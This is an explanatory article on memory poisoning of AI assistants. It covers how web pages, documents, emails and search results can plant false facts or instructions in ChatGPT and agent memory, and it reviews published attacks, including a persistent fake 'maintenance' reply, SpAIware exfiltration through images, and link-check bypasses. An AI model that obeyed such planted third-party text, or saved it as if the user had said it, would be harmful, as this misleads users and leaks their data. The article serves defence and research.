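# How documents, web pages and emails can write to an AI assistant's memory

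## What is an assistant's memory, and who may write to it?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot are products that companies build around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most of these assistants now have a memory, which means they keep notes about the user after a conversation ends and use them in later ones. Memory saves people from explaining their job, family or diet in every new chat. It also creates a security problem, because in many products the model decides what to note, often while processing text that other people wrote, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The author of that text can sometimes get a false claim, or an instruction the user never gave, into the user's notes. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

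### How a model that keeps nothing can remember

A language model on its own keeps nothing between conversations. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and chatting with a user does not change them. The model's only information about a conversation comes from the prompt, which is all the text the surrounding software sends it for a given reply. Within a chat, the software includes the earlier messages in each new prompt, so the model can refer back to them. A new chat starts without them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent memory, describes the same pattern in agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks by operating other software. The usual agent takes a task, calls its tools, returns a result and resets.

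So memory has to come from the software, which saves some text in a memory store and puts some of that text back into a later prompt. When ChatGPT's memory was new, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got ChatGPT to show its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation, and found a section of saved memories at the end. His post, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* (2024), also contains the first demonstration that a document could add entries to that section.

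The stored text takes several forms. The simplest is the saved fact, a short entry that the user or the model adds. Google's undated help page *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives as examples that the user doesn't own a car and that Gemini should always give vegetarian recipes. The same list holds both facts, like the first example, and instructions, like the second.

A profile is a broader description of the user that the software compiles from many past chats, and it can include details the user may not have asked it to save. Summaries condense a session, or a day of sessions, into a few paragraphs that later chats can start from. Agents that write code or carry out tasks on a computer often keep files instead, such as notes on a project's conventions or a written procedure that worked last time. Such stored text can affect actions as well as answers. Ding and colleagues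 point out that a remembered preference can silently determine the settings an agent uses when it calls a tool, and that an agent can repeat a procedure that worked once in a situation where it no longer fits.

### One memory, written and read back

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, a study of memory poisoning, reduce all this to two steps. When the assistant handles some input U, the memory store M becomes M′:

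M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

W is the writer, whatever part of the system selects things to keep, and the new store is the old store plus W's selection. The writer may be the assistant's own model, which issues a command to save something. It may also be a memory manager, a separate process that reads the conversation and picks out what to store. In a later session the user sends a new input U′, and the assistant produces an answer y:

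y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

R is the retriever, which picks entries from the store. G is the language model, which generates the answer from the new question and the entries R picked.

Suppose a user asks for a birthday cake recipe and mentions that she is allergic to peanuts. Her message is U. W adds a line to the store saying that she has a peanut allergy, but records nothing about the birthday. A month later she opens a new chat and asks where to eat on Friday. Her question, U′, doesn't mention peanuts. R returns the allergy entry because it is relevant to a question about food, the software places it in the prompt beside her question, and G can steer her away from a satay restaurant. If she had asked for help with a tax form, a good retriever would not have returned the entry. Some designs instead put the same summary into every new conversation, so R does almost no selecting.

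The harmless memory can fail at any of these points. W may not save the allergy, R may not return it, or G may receive it but not use it. A poisoned memory can fail at the same points, so Pulipaka and colleagues count an attack as complete only when the system writes the false entry, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it.

The equations are simplified. The union sign suggests a store that only grows, while real products also merge, revise and delete entries. What goes into U matters more for security. Pulipaka and colleagues define it as a pair, (q, d), where q is the user's own request and d is any further material she attached or linked. The writer receives both. If she had pasted in a cake recipe from a blogger who mentions his own egg allergy, W could have saved his allergy as well as hers, or instead of it.

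### What the products do in late 2026

Vendors revise these designs every few months, so the dates matter.

In late October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* described two designs. The older one keeps a list of separate saved memories, and the newer one, which OpenAI calls improved memory, continually updates a broader summary. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (directions users write in the settings), files in the user's Library, and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct the summary, but OpenAI warns that it may leave things out, and that the list of sources under an answer may not show everything that influenced the answer.

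OpenAI's definition of a saved memory has also broadened to include details the user didn't ask ChatGPT to remember. In June 2026, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* still defined saved memories as details the user had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. The October page adds details that ChatGPT saves by itself as useful context.

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as it stood at the end of August 2026, Claude saves separate topics during a chat, either unprompted or because the user has told it to remember something. An older design, which Anthropic still documents for Enterprise customers, combines past chats into one summary every 24 hours. Memory is on by default for individual plans. Claude Cowork, a product for handing Claude longer tasks, shares the same memory when it runs in the cloud, so information from a task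 can carry back into chat. By default, Claude does not store sensitive subjects, and Anthropic lists health among them, so the peanut allergy might never be saved unless the user had changed that setting.

Google has built Gemini's memory in stages over the year. From 20 January 2026, users in the United States with paid plans could connect Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to Gemini, with the connections off by default, according to Google's *Release Notes*. On 26 March Google announced that it was renaming the "past chats" feature "memories", and added a way to import memories from other AI apps. A help page from the same month lists past chats, the user's instructions and connected apps as the material Google uses to personalise answers. The memory setting was on by default when Google brought it to Britain in the spring, according to the company's *Gemini launches new personalisation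 features in the UK*.

Gemini users had no simple way to see what it remembered about them until November, when Google launched a page called Memory summary. Users can edit or delete what Gemini retains and check when it added or changed an item, according to *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (2026) from WAM, the Emirates news agency. The reviewer for Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* found bullet points there on his background, relationships, work and interests. Google had said the feature was for paying adults in the United States, but he could open it from a free account.

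In February 2026, Microsoft stated that Copilot automatically saves key information from work chats. By late October, Microsoft's description was that Copilot asks the user first when something seems important enough to keep, and shows a "Memory updated" notice after a user tells it to remember something. On the same page, Microsoft also stated that what Copilot infers from chats becomes memories, so Copilot may not ask about everything it saves. In May, while the feature was in preview, Microsoft had told administrators that they could not restrict what type of information Copilot adds to memory, and that memory actions leave no entries in the audit log.

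In all four products, software chooses at least part of what goes into memory. Deleting a chat in ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot does not delete the separate memories created from it, so a user who deletes a conversation after reading something odd in it may not have removed its effects.

### Principals, third parties and the confused deputy

An assistant's principals are the parties whose instructions it is meant to follow: the user, the business that deploys it, and the developer. If an airline puts a chatbot on its website, the airline and the passenger typing into the chatbot are both principals. Third-party content is any text or image that the assistant reads during a task and that no principal wrote as an instruction. A web page is still third-party content when the user asks for a summary of it, because asking what a page says is different from asking the assistant to obey it. An email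 from the user's boss is also third-party content, because the boss is not a principal of the user's assistant, even if she can give the user orders.

Write authority is the right to determine what goes into memory and what a stored entry may later justify. A traveller may be glad for the assistant to note a check-in time from a hotel's email, but would object if the assistant also took from that email a rule about which hotels to book in future. Principals hold write authority, within whatever limits the product sets, and the hotel does not.

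Language models are poor at keeping this distinction because instructions from principals and third-party content both arrive as text in the same prompt. Developers mark which part is which and train their models to treat the parts differently, but this trained behavior sometimes fails. An attacker can therefore place instructions in material that the assistant will read, and the model may follow them as if a principal had given them. Kai Greshake and colleagues named this attack "indirect prompt injection" in their 2023 paper *Not what you've signed up for*. It is indirect because the attacker doesn't type into the chat.

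Pulipaka and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only some of the material d that accompanies the user's request. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, its system prompt or the memory store, cannot write to the store directly, and takes no part in the later conversation.

Computer security has an older name for this kind of failure, the confused deputy. It refers to a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have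 permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote its output there and destroyed the billing records.

An assistant with a memory is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. It needs permission to write to the user's store, and the author of a web page has no such permission. If text on the page leads the assistant to save an entry, the assistant has used its own permission on the author's behalf. The assistant's case is arguably harder than the compiler's. Hardy's remedy was to make the user hand over a permission together with the file name, so that the compiler never had to work out whose authority it was using. An assistant usually has to rely on the text itself to work out what anyone wants, and the attacker has written some of that text.

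### Why persistence matters

If an assistant has no memory, an indirect prompt injection can do damage only while the page or email containing it is part of the conversation. The assistant may still leak data or take an unsafe action, which can be serious, but the injection doesn't carry over to the next chat. When an assistant does have memory, reading the page once can affect many later conversations, including ones that begin long after the user has closed it. Pulipaka and colleagues give a minor example and a serious one. A false memory that the user prefers some brand of drink would bias later shopping advice. A false memory about where she wants her exported files sent could cause the assistant to send them to an outsider, a form of exfiltration (sending a user's data to someone else without her consent).

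Persistence also undermines the usual way of judging whether an assistant is safe. Ding and colleagues observe that if an agent resets after each task, a designer can look at one episode at a time. The agent is behaving well if the current prompt is clean and it has permission for its current tool calls. That reasoning fails once stored text can shape the next action. The woman looking for a restaurant on Friday may type an innocent question into a new chat that contains no web page or attachment. Filtering her question for hidden instructions would find nothing, because the false entry is already in the assistant's memory.

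## How does text from a document or web page become a stored memory?

An assistant can add to its memory store in several ways, and outside text can get in through each of them. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four such routes, which they call write channels. They tested their scheme on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

A channel is identified by what triggers the write and what decides the content of the new entry. Dash and colleagues use "write authority" for whatever decides the content in practice. Only the assistant's principals have the right to decide it. Memory poisoning becomes possible when text from someone without that right determines what the assistant stores.

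A write is direct if a command specifies the content, and inferred if the model determines what to store. In Dash and colleagues' notation, channel i has a trigger condition τᵢ and a decision function φᵢ: C → {0, 1}, which takes the context C and returns 1 if the write goes ahead. The context is everything in the prompt, including any web page the assistant has just read, so the page is an input to the decision even if the user only asked what the page says.

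For example, a woman planning a trip to an island might ask her assistant to read a travel page and tell her when the ferries run. The timetable on the page is correct, but the page's author falsely names an agency as the ferry company's official booking agent. The woman has said nothing about where she wants to book.

### The four write channels

The simplest channel is an explicit instruction to remember something. The instruction triggers the write and specifies the content, so the model exercises no judgement about what to store. Assistants need this channel so that users can save facts about themselves. *Which File Does What?*, part of Nous Research's documentation for Hermes, tells users to ask the agent to remember such facts, for instance that they prefer concise answers.

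Now suppose the travel page contains an instruction for AI assistants to remember the agency for future bookings. If the model mistakes this instruction for the woman's own request, it saves the entry. It may even record the agency as her preference, which would make the entry wrong about what she wants as well as about which agency is official.

Developers often also put a standing policy in the system prompt, telling the model to save useful information. Any text that arrives during a task can then trigger a write, and the model decides what to save by judging whether the text fits the policy. Because this write is inferred, the travel page no longer needs to contain an instruction and can state in ordinary prose that the agency is the official one. The model is helping someone who will soon need a ticket, so a fact about tickets looks worth keeping. In saving it, the model is following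 the developer's policy as best it can, and a conscientious secretary might write it down too.

The next channel is compaction, in which the software condenses a session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a session nears that limit or ends, some systems have the model summarise the history and save the result. The summary's content depends on the summarising prompt and on what the model treats as important, so this write is also inferred.

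Suppose a woman planning a trip has given an assistant her dates and compared some hotels by the time it summarizes the session. The summary might record that she travels in June and that a particular agency is the official booking agent. The first item came from her and the second from a travel page, but both are written the same way in the summary. In 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated memory poisoning through a session summary on an Amazon Bedrock agent.

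Some agents, including Hermes, also write procedures for themselves. Completing a task, recovering from an error or receiving a correction can prompt the agent to save the steps it took as a reusable skill. The agent decides what to save by judging which steps are worth repeating, so this write is also inferred.

Suppose the woman now asks the assistant to buy her ticket. It goes to the agency's site, because the travel page named the agency, and buys a valid ticket. It then saves a procedure for booking ferries that includes opening that site. The agency may have charged her double, but the assistant counts the purchase as a success. When she asks about a different ferry next year, the assistant may load the procedure and go back to the agency. If she had asked the assistant to save the procedure, Dash and colleagues would count the write as an explicit instruction, because they sort channels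 by what triggers the write, not by the kind of entry.

Text can also enter memory outside the four channels. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) includes memory that one agent shares with another, so the woman's assistant might receive the false claim from an agent that read the page for someone else. Dash and colleagues leave shared stores out of their analysis. Users can also add unwanted entries by hand. *Bad Memory* (2026) notes that people now share ready-made memory and instruction files for coding agents, and that anyone who pastes one in adopts every instruction it contains.

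### Visible commands and ordinary facts

The travel page's author can get the agency into memory in two ways. One is to tell the assistant to remember something. Dash and colleagues call such content strong-signal because the raw text contains a pattern, such as a command to save, that a program could learn to detect. The other is to claim that the agency is official. This is weak-signal content, which has no such pattern and reads like any other fact.

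A page naming the real booking agent would contain a sentence of the same form, so a filter can't tell the true sentence from the false one by wording alone. It would need to check with the ferry company or apply a rule about whether a web page may put booking advice into memory. Dash and colleagues found that existing filters for prompt injection caught weak-signal content much less often than strong-signal content.

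Dash and colleagues class poisoning through compaction as strong-signal, but their test set includes versions of it that blend into the surrounding document. Signal strength is a property of the text, and it only partly corresponds to the channel, which is how the assistant came to store that text.

Weak-signal content may also be more typical. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) instructs a model to judge whether poisoning attempts have succeeded, and tells it that they usually plant a fact or preference from which the agent will later infer what to do. The judge must count an entry as poisoned even if it only makes the attacker's organisation seem more credible, for example by naming it as the maintainer of something. The false booking agent closely fits this description. An entry recording that the agency is official contains no instruction, but an assistant that reads it while buying a ferry ticket will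 probably use the agency.

### The nine vulnerabilities

Dash and colleagues trace the problem to nine vulnerabilities: two in the model, two in developers' prompts, and five in the architecture of the surrounding system. They match each vulnerability to the channels it exposes.

| Level | Vulnerability | Channels exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Failure to separate instructions from data | Explicit instruction |
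| Model | Failure to track which source supplied what | Standing policy, compaction |
| Prompt | Vague policy on what to save | Standing policy |
| Prompt | Summarising prompt that ignores sources | Compaction |
| Architecture | No check between decision and storage | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
| Architecture | One context shared by all sources | Explicit instruction, standing policy, compaction |
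| Architecture | Compaction trigger that outside text can influence | Compaction |
| Architecture | No check on new procedures | Task to procedure |
| Architecture | Self-improvement that builds on a bad procedure | Task to procedure |

Indirect prompt injection exploits the model's failure to separate instructions from data. Developers use role labels to mark the parts of a prompt, such as the user's message and the output of a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models rely less on these labels than on how the text sounds.

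The researchers put identical passages under different labels and trained a classifier on the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the differences that the labels caused. When the model was then given text whose style conflicted with its label, the classifier's readings matched the style rather than the label. Injections also succeeded more often when those readings showed more confusion about roles. So if the sentence on the travel page sounds like a user's request, the model may process it as one, even though the label correctly marks it as a web page.

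The second failure in the model concerns sources. By the time an assistant decides what to keep, its context may hold the woman's messages, several web pages and some older memories. Dash and colleagues argue that the model cannot reliably tell which of these supplied a given fact, so it may trust the claim about the agency as much as the woman's own travel dates. This error can occur even if the page contains no instructions. The model can correctly treat the claim as information rather than a command and still store it as something the user has established. Dash and colleagues' table links this failure to both the standing policy and compaction, but their appendix mentions only the policy. Compaction is probably affected too, since a summary draws on the whole session.

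The prompts make these errors more likely to result in a memory write. In the version Dash and colleagues examined, OpenClaw's system prompt instructed the model to save information that was relevant or important. Almost anything on a travel page is relevant to a person planning a trip. A policy like this specifies what subject matter to save but not which sources to trust. An outsider can write text that satisfies the policy without having seen it.

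A narrower policy would keep out more false entries, but it would be somewhat less useful to people who like an assistant that remembers things without being asked. Of the two agents, Hermes saves more freely, and Dash and colleagues found it easier to poison. Summarising prompts have a similar weakness, because they typically don't require the model to distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. Ding and colleagues add that a summary can score well on tests of recall even if it drops the attributions needed to trace an error later.

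Checking entries before they are stored would reduce this risk, but in the systems Dash and colleagues describe, the software saves whatever the model decides to save. Ding and colleagues identify validation as the missing step. Before an entry can influence anything, they would have the system check that it comes from a trusted source and that whoever authorised it still has the authority to do so. A typical vector store, a database that finds entries by similarity of meaning, has no such step and makes every entry available for retrieval immediately.

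Of the 435 works in the survey, 87 touch on validation, and most of those only filter entries at retrieval. These figures show how little attention researchers have given the problem, but they are weaker evidence about what products do. Some products have a partial check. Microsoft says that Copilot asks the user before keeping some things, so a woman who had never heard of the agency would at least have a chance to refuse.

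The remaining architectural vulnerabilities are narrower. A shared context lets a page influence decisions unrelated to summarising it. Outside text also takes up room in the context window, so whoever writes a page has some effect on when the software compacts (condenses) the session. As Dash and colleagues acknowledge, the lack of a check on new procedures is the same defect as the missing check on other entries, but its consequences are worse because a procedure directly controls what the agent does next.

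Unlike the others, self-improvement acts after the write. Dash and colleagues attribute it only to Hermes, which revises its procedures as it uses them and treats each step that ran without error as sound. If visiting the agency's site never produces an error, later versions of the booking procedure will be built around that step. Lin and colleagues describe a study by Shang and colleagues in which agents learned new skills from old ones over several rounds. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything descended from them recovered more, but not all.

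The nine vulnerabilities overlap, and a planted memory usually needs several at once. For the plain claim about the agency to enter through the standing policy, the model has to fail to track the claim's source, the policy has to be loose enough to admit the claim, and the software has to store the result without checking it. A reliable check at the last step could stop the entry even after both earlier failures. Dash and colleagues therefore want defences at the point of writing to memory, and don't think screening incoming text is enough.

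### Who does the writing

Where a developer could put such a check depends partly on whether the assistant's own model or a memory manager writes the memory. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write to memory themselves, by calling a tool. Mem0, a memory product that developers can add to their assistants, uses a manager that runs after the assistant answers.

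When the model saves a memory by calling a tool, it decides to save while answering the user. Because the call is a separate event, the surrounding software can in principle hold it back, ask the user about it, or refuse it because a web page is in the context. If a manager saves memories later, the software has no such chance during the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues note that defences cannot then act in real time, since the manager runs only after the assistant has taken in the page. The manager also decides separately from the assistant, so it could record the claim about the agency even if the assistant had told the woman that the claim looked doubtful.

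A manager still has some advantages. It isn't trying to carry out the user's request, so a command on the page may influence it less, and a developer could show it only the user's messages. In Pulipaka and colleagues' main tests, the manager stored the planted entry less often than the tool-calling model did, for all six models. Dash and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for managers. A manager's writes are inferred, and it resembles compaction in its timing and the standing policy in how it selects what to store.

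Memory managers also rewrite what they keep, which can make a claim look better founded than it was. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave Mem0 and a similar product, LangMem, second-hand remarks, such as a report that a user had mentioned a colleague's promotion. Both products turned every such remark into a statement of fact about the colleague's access rights. A comparison store that kept the original words never did this.

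Kwon then gave differently worded claims to five models that had to approve or refuse access requests. When the memory flatly stated that the colleague was an administrator, all five wrongly approved 81 per cent of requests. Attributing the statement to a user made little difference on four of the five, but adding the word "probably" cut the rate to 40 per cent or less on every model. How certain the memory sounded therefore affected the models' decisions much more than where it came from, and the memory products had made the claims sound more certain.

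These scenarios were small and hand-built, and Kwon warns against reading the percentages as estimates for other settings. However, there is some independent evidence of the rewriting itself. Lin and colleagues report a study by Mao and colleagues in which stored notes sometimes expressed a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Agents relied on the claim less once the researchers edited the notes.

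No attacker has to be involved. In some of Kwon's tests, the colleague really had been an administrator but lost the role later, in a session the memory product was not given. Both products kept the old fact with no indication of how old it was. If the travel page had said only that some visitors believed the agency was official, a memory manager could, in the same way, leave out that this was only their belief and store it as a fact about ferries in the memory of the woman's assistant.

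### How a memory gains authority on its way back

After an entry is stored, the software still has to retrieve it. Some systems pick the entries closest in meaning to the user's question, some have another model choose, and some load every entry. The software then adds the chosen entries to the new prompt, and their position there affects how strongly they influence the model's response.

Hermes keeps its memory in two short files, one for the agent's notes and one for the user's profile, and inserts both into the system prompt when a session starts, according to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*. Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly* lists them there alongside the agent's identity, the operator's instructions and the index of skills. So the line about the agency would appear in every session, whether or not the woman asked about ferries. ChatGPT's saved memories were also in its system prompt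 when Rehberger examined it in 2024.

In Hermes, the copy inserted into the system prompt stays fixed until the next session, so an entry saved halfway through a chat doesn't change that chat's prompt. The woman might therefore see nothing unusual on the day her assistant read the travel page. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw looks in its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. They think this difference helps explain why planted entries influenced later sessions much more often in Hermes.

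The same pattern appears in agents other than Hermes. In *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) examined which role label 12 agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, give each kind of text. Model vendors rank these roles and train their models to favour the higher ones when instructions conflict. OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest, is system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Li and colleagues found that web pages and other tool output typically receive a low-ranked role, while memory files often receive one of the top two. OpenClaw's daily memory notes, for example, receive the second-highest role.

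A sentence on a web page can therefore start near the bottom of the ranking, be saved to a memory file, and return near the top with its wording unchanged. It also outlasts the session in which the assistant read the page. Li and colleagues reported their findings to the developers, who made changes in newer versions of Codex and Gemini CLI in response.

By this stage the attack can work even if the model makes no mistake. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) observes that the surrounding software can carry untrusted text into a new prompt under a user or system role, and the model can then follow the ranking perfectly and still give the text too much weight. Training a model to defer more strictly to its system prompt would protect the woman while she is reading the travel page, but it would make her more vulnerable a month later, when the claim about the agency has become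 part of the system prompt.

Developers had a reason to rank memory so highly, since entries that the user wrote or checked deserve about as much trust as the user does. *Bad Memory* notes that this trust is no longer justified once the files contain material from untrusted sources. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a later session then inherits a decision about authority that no human made. The paper also cites work by Patlan and colleagues showing that agents can be more vulnerable to a planted memory than to a direct injection, because they treat the stored entry as established context. When the woman asks for a ferry ticket the following spring, her assistant's system prompt contains both the developer's instructions and the claim that the agency is the official booking agent, with no indication that the claim came from a travel page.

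## What did researchers get ChatGPT to remember in 2024 and 2025?

Rehberger began testing ChatGPT's memory soon after OpenAI introduced it, and reported his first results in May 2024. Over the next year and a half, he and researchers at the security companies Tenable, Zenity and Radware got ChatGPT to store false facts about the user, an instruction to stop answering questions, and rules for sending the user's conversations to an outsider. The researchers prepared the material for all of these demonstrations, which establish what ChatGPT would do on a particular date but don't show how often this happened to ordinary users.

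### Documents, images and web pages

Rehberger tested whether ChatGPT would call its memory tool when the command to remember something came from outside material rather than from the user. He tried a document from a connected app, an uploaded image and a web page.

Rehberger had little trouble using connected documents, a feature OpenAI had just introduced that let users add files from Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive to a chat. When he referred to a Google Doc containing a list of things to remember, ChatGPT saved each item as a separate memory and then used them in a new chat. In a video version, he hid the list inside a longer document. According to Embrace The Red, he could plant dozens of entries at once, and a simple instruction could also make ChatGPT delete all its existing memories. Deletion may be worse for users, because they can remove a false entry once they find it but may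 not remember everything ChatGPT had saved about them.

The first method he got working used an image. He uploaded a picture containing instructions and asked ChatGPT to analyse it. ChatGPT followed the instructions and updated its memory.

The false facts were deliberately silly. In one test, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked ice cream and cookies. In a demonstration later that year, it recorded that the user was 102 years old and lived in the Matrix. Anyone reading through her memories would spot such entries at once, but she might not notice a plausible false claim about a ferry company's booking agent.

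The user did get a sign that something had happened. ChatGPT showed the words "Memory updated" above its answer, and clicking on them revealed the change. Rehberger advised users to look out for this notice, although it appeared only after ChatGPT had made the change. (Whether people notice such messages is a separate question.)

Rehberger also got a web page to write to ChatGPT's memory, though this was harder than with images or connected documents. At first, ChatGPT fetched his page but refused to call the memory tool. He had found it very easy to attack ChatGPT through web pages the year before, so he concluded that OpenAI had quietly added some protection. He wondered whether a fixed rule in the software blocked tools once a chat contained text from the web, but a reworded page did write to memory, which such a rule would have prevented. One version delayed the save until a later message,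 a trick he had already used on Google's Gemini. Neither of his two approaches worked every time. He took this to mean that the model itself was refusing, or perhaps that a second model was checking it, and he could not see why images and connected documents had no protection at all.

The browsing protection did not last long. In a follow-up, Embrace the Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, Rehberger described web pages that added or erased memories "close to 100%" of the time. He hadn't needed any sophisticated technique. He blamed the shared context, which put the web page, the user's message and the system prompt inside one trust boundary. OpenAI already let builders of custom versions of ChatGPT mark an action as consequential, which gave the user control over it. Rehberger was surprised that the company hadn't been as strict with its own built-in tools, especially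 after adding memory.

### Stored instructions

An instruction in memory can affect every answer, while a false fact can do harm only when it bears on a question. Rehberger's next demonstration, in Embrace the Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, used such an instruction to make ChatGPT useless. A web page or an uploaded document led ChatGPT to record, as if it were the user's preference, that it should answer every question with the same apology about maintenance. It then did so in both the current chat and new ones. Security researchers call an attack that stops someone from using a system a denial of service, and Rehberger believed this was the first to persist through an assistant's memory.

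ChatGPT again displayed "Memory updated" when it saved the entry. The user could recover by deleting the entry in the settings or turning memory off. But someone who had never opened those settings might reasonably believe the apology and wait for OpenAI to finish its maintenance.

In September 2024 Rehberger published a more serious case in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* on Embrace the Red. It combined the memory flaw with an older one in how ChatGPT displayed pictures from other websites. ChatGPT's request for a picture could include text, which an attacker who controlled the picture's server could read. Rehberger had reported the older flaw to OpenAI in April 2023. That December, OpenAI added a check on whether a link was safe, but only to the web version of ChatGPT. The iPhone app still lacked the check, as did the macOS and Android apps that OpenAI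 released in 2024.

Rehberger's web page got ChatGPT to store an instruction to send out the user's messages and its own replies. ChatGPT then followed that instruction in every new chat, which made the leak permanent. The picture could be invisible, so the user saw no sign on the screen that the messages were being sent out.

OpenAI fixed the macOS app that month, in version 1.2024.247, so that it no longer sent messages out through pictures. As Rehberger pointed out, a website or untrusted document could still make ChatGPT remember whatever its author liked. A planted instruction to send out conversations would now have failed at its last step, but the fix did nothing about the maintenance apology or the false facts, which needed no outside server.

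In October 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that, even after the repair, the link check trusted certain large sites that an attacker could also use. Embrace the Red's *AI Domination* describes the attack he built on this. A page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, planted an instruction for ChatGPT to return to GitHub for new orders whenever the user began a conversation. By changing those orders, Rehberger got ChatGPT to record that its user was 102 and in the Matrix, and it later drew a picture of the user based on those entries. Once ChatGPT had read the first page, an attacker could keep choosing new memories for it to store without the user opening anything else of his. Rehberger recommended that ChatGPT ask the user before storing a memory.

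Some of the trusted sites he had reported could still be used to extract data well into 2025, when he published Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*. By then ChatGPT's system prompt also included material from the user's recent chats, so a single malicious PDF could expose past conversations as well as saved memories. OpenAI tightened the check around August 2025. According to Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the change stopped the attacks he had demonstrated earlier. He called it a significant improvement, but noted that it addressed only how data leaves and that OpenAI did not claim it would prevent prompt injection.

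### Browsing through a second model

Tenable found that ChatGPT had another layer of protection when it opened web pages. When a user supplied an address, a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, read the page and gave ChatGPT an answer. SearchGPT couldn't access the user's memories or the rest of the conversation. Tenable checked this by saving a memory that replies should include emojis, and SearchGPT's replies had none.

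The arrangement was presumably a security measure, since a web page that hijacked SearchGPT would find no private information to steal and no memory to alter. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* shows how a page could still reach the user's memory through ChatGPT. The page could get SearchGPT to include an instruction in the answer it sent back to ChatGPT, which then followed the instruction and updated its memory.

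So SearchGPT read the page but couldn't write to memory, while ChatGPT could write to memory and trusted what SearchGPT sent it. Keeping the user's memories away from SearchGPT didn't protect ChatGPT from SearchGPT's output, which could still contain the page author's words. Passing through SearchGPT may even have made those words look more trustworthy. Tenable found that ChatGPT treated instructions in SearchGPT's answers as part of its own side of the conversation, and described this as ChatGPT injecting prompts into itself.

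An attacker could also use the comments on someone else's page. Tenable tested this by setting up blogs, leaving instructions in the comments and asking ChatGPT to summarise the posts. For the woman planning her island trip, a stranger's comment on a legitimate travel page could end up in her assistant's memory.

Tenable first contacted OpenAI on 23 December 2024 and sent its full report a week later. Between January and March 2025, it asked OpenAI for updates six times. The advisory it then published listed the flaw as unpatched, and still did in October 2026. This is weak evidence that the flaw still exists, because the advisory's timeline ends in March 2025 and Tenable may not have updated the page since.

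In November 2025, Tenable's *HackedGPT* combined this finding with six others, several of which made a planted memory easier to deliver or harder to notice. A question that led ChatGPT to search the web could bring up a site the attacker had prepared, so the user didn't have to name a page. Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025) had reported this separately. A fault in how ChatGPT's website displayed text could hide SearchGPT's instruction from the user while leaving it readable to ChatGPT. Attackers also had a new way past the link check, which accepted every address belonging to Microsoft's search engine Bing, including those that forward visitors to other sites. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) had also listed this bypass as unresolved.

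In the memory demonstration, ChatGPT stored an entry to the effect that the user wanted every reply to include something that would leak her private information. The "Memory updated" notice still appeared when it did so. ChatGPT then leaked some of that information with every reply, in any chat.

Tenable did most of this work on the model GPT-4o. It wrote that the vulnerabilities were present in GPT-5, and its post includes successful GPT-5 examples for three of its four complete attacks. For the fourth, the memory attack, Tenable gives only a GPT-4o example. It is quite possible that the memory attack worked on GPT-5 too, but the evidence for that is weaker than the post's opening suggests.

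### What OpenAI fixed in 2025

Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix "some" of the seven flaws, but did not say which. One well-documented fix concerned links that contained a ready-made prompt. When a user clicked one, ChatGPT's website submitted the prompt as if she had typed it, so a link could include a request to save something to memory. The flaw was in the website, which wrongly treated a click as the user's consent to the prompt, rather than in the model, which received the request as an ordinary message from the user.

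Tenable reported the problem in April 2025, and OpenAI announced a fix for all users two weeks later. In May, Tenable found that the attack still worked. In July, OpenAI replied that it had added protections against automatic submission and improved its link check, according to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025).

That same month OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other tools for the user, and switched memory off for it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) attributes this to the risk that an attacker might use prompt injection to extract data from memory. It does not mention false entries being added to memory, though switching memory off prevents that too.

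Zenity's 2025 attack required only the target's email address. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* describes how an email triggered a prompt injection that gave access to the user's Google Drive and planted memories that could affect later sessions. OpenAI paid a bounty of $1,111. *Pwn the Enterprise* lists the attack as fixed, meaning that the injection Zenity had used no longer worked. The fix may not have blocked other injections sent the same way.

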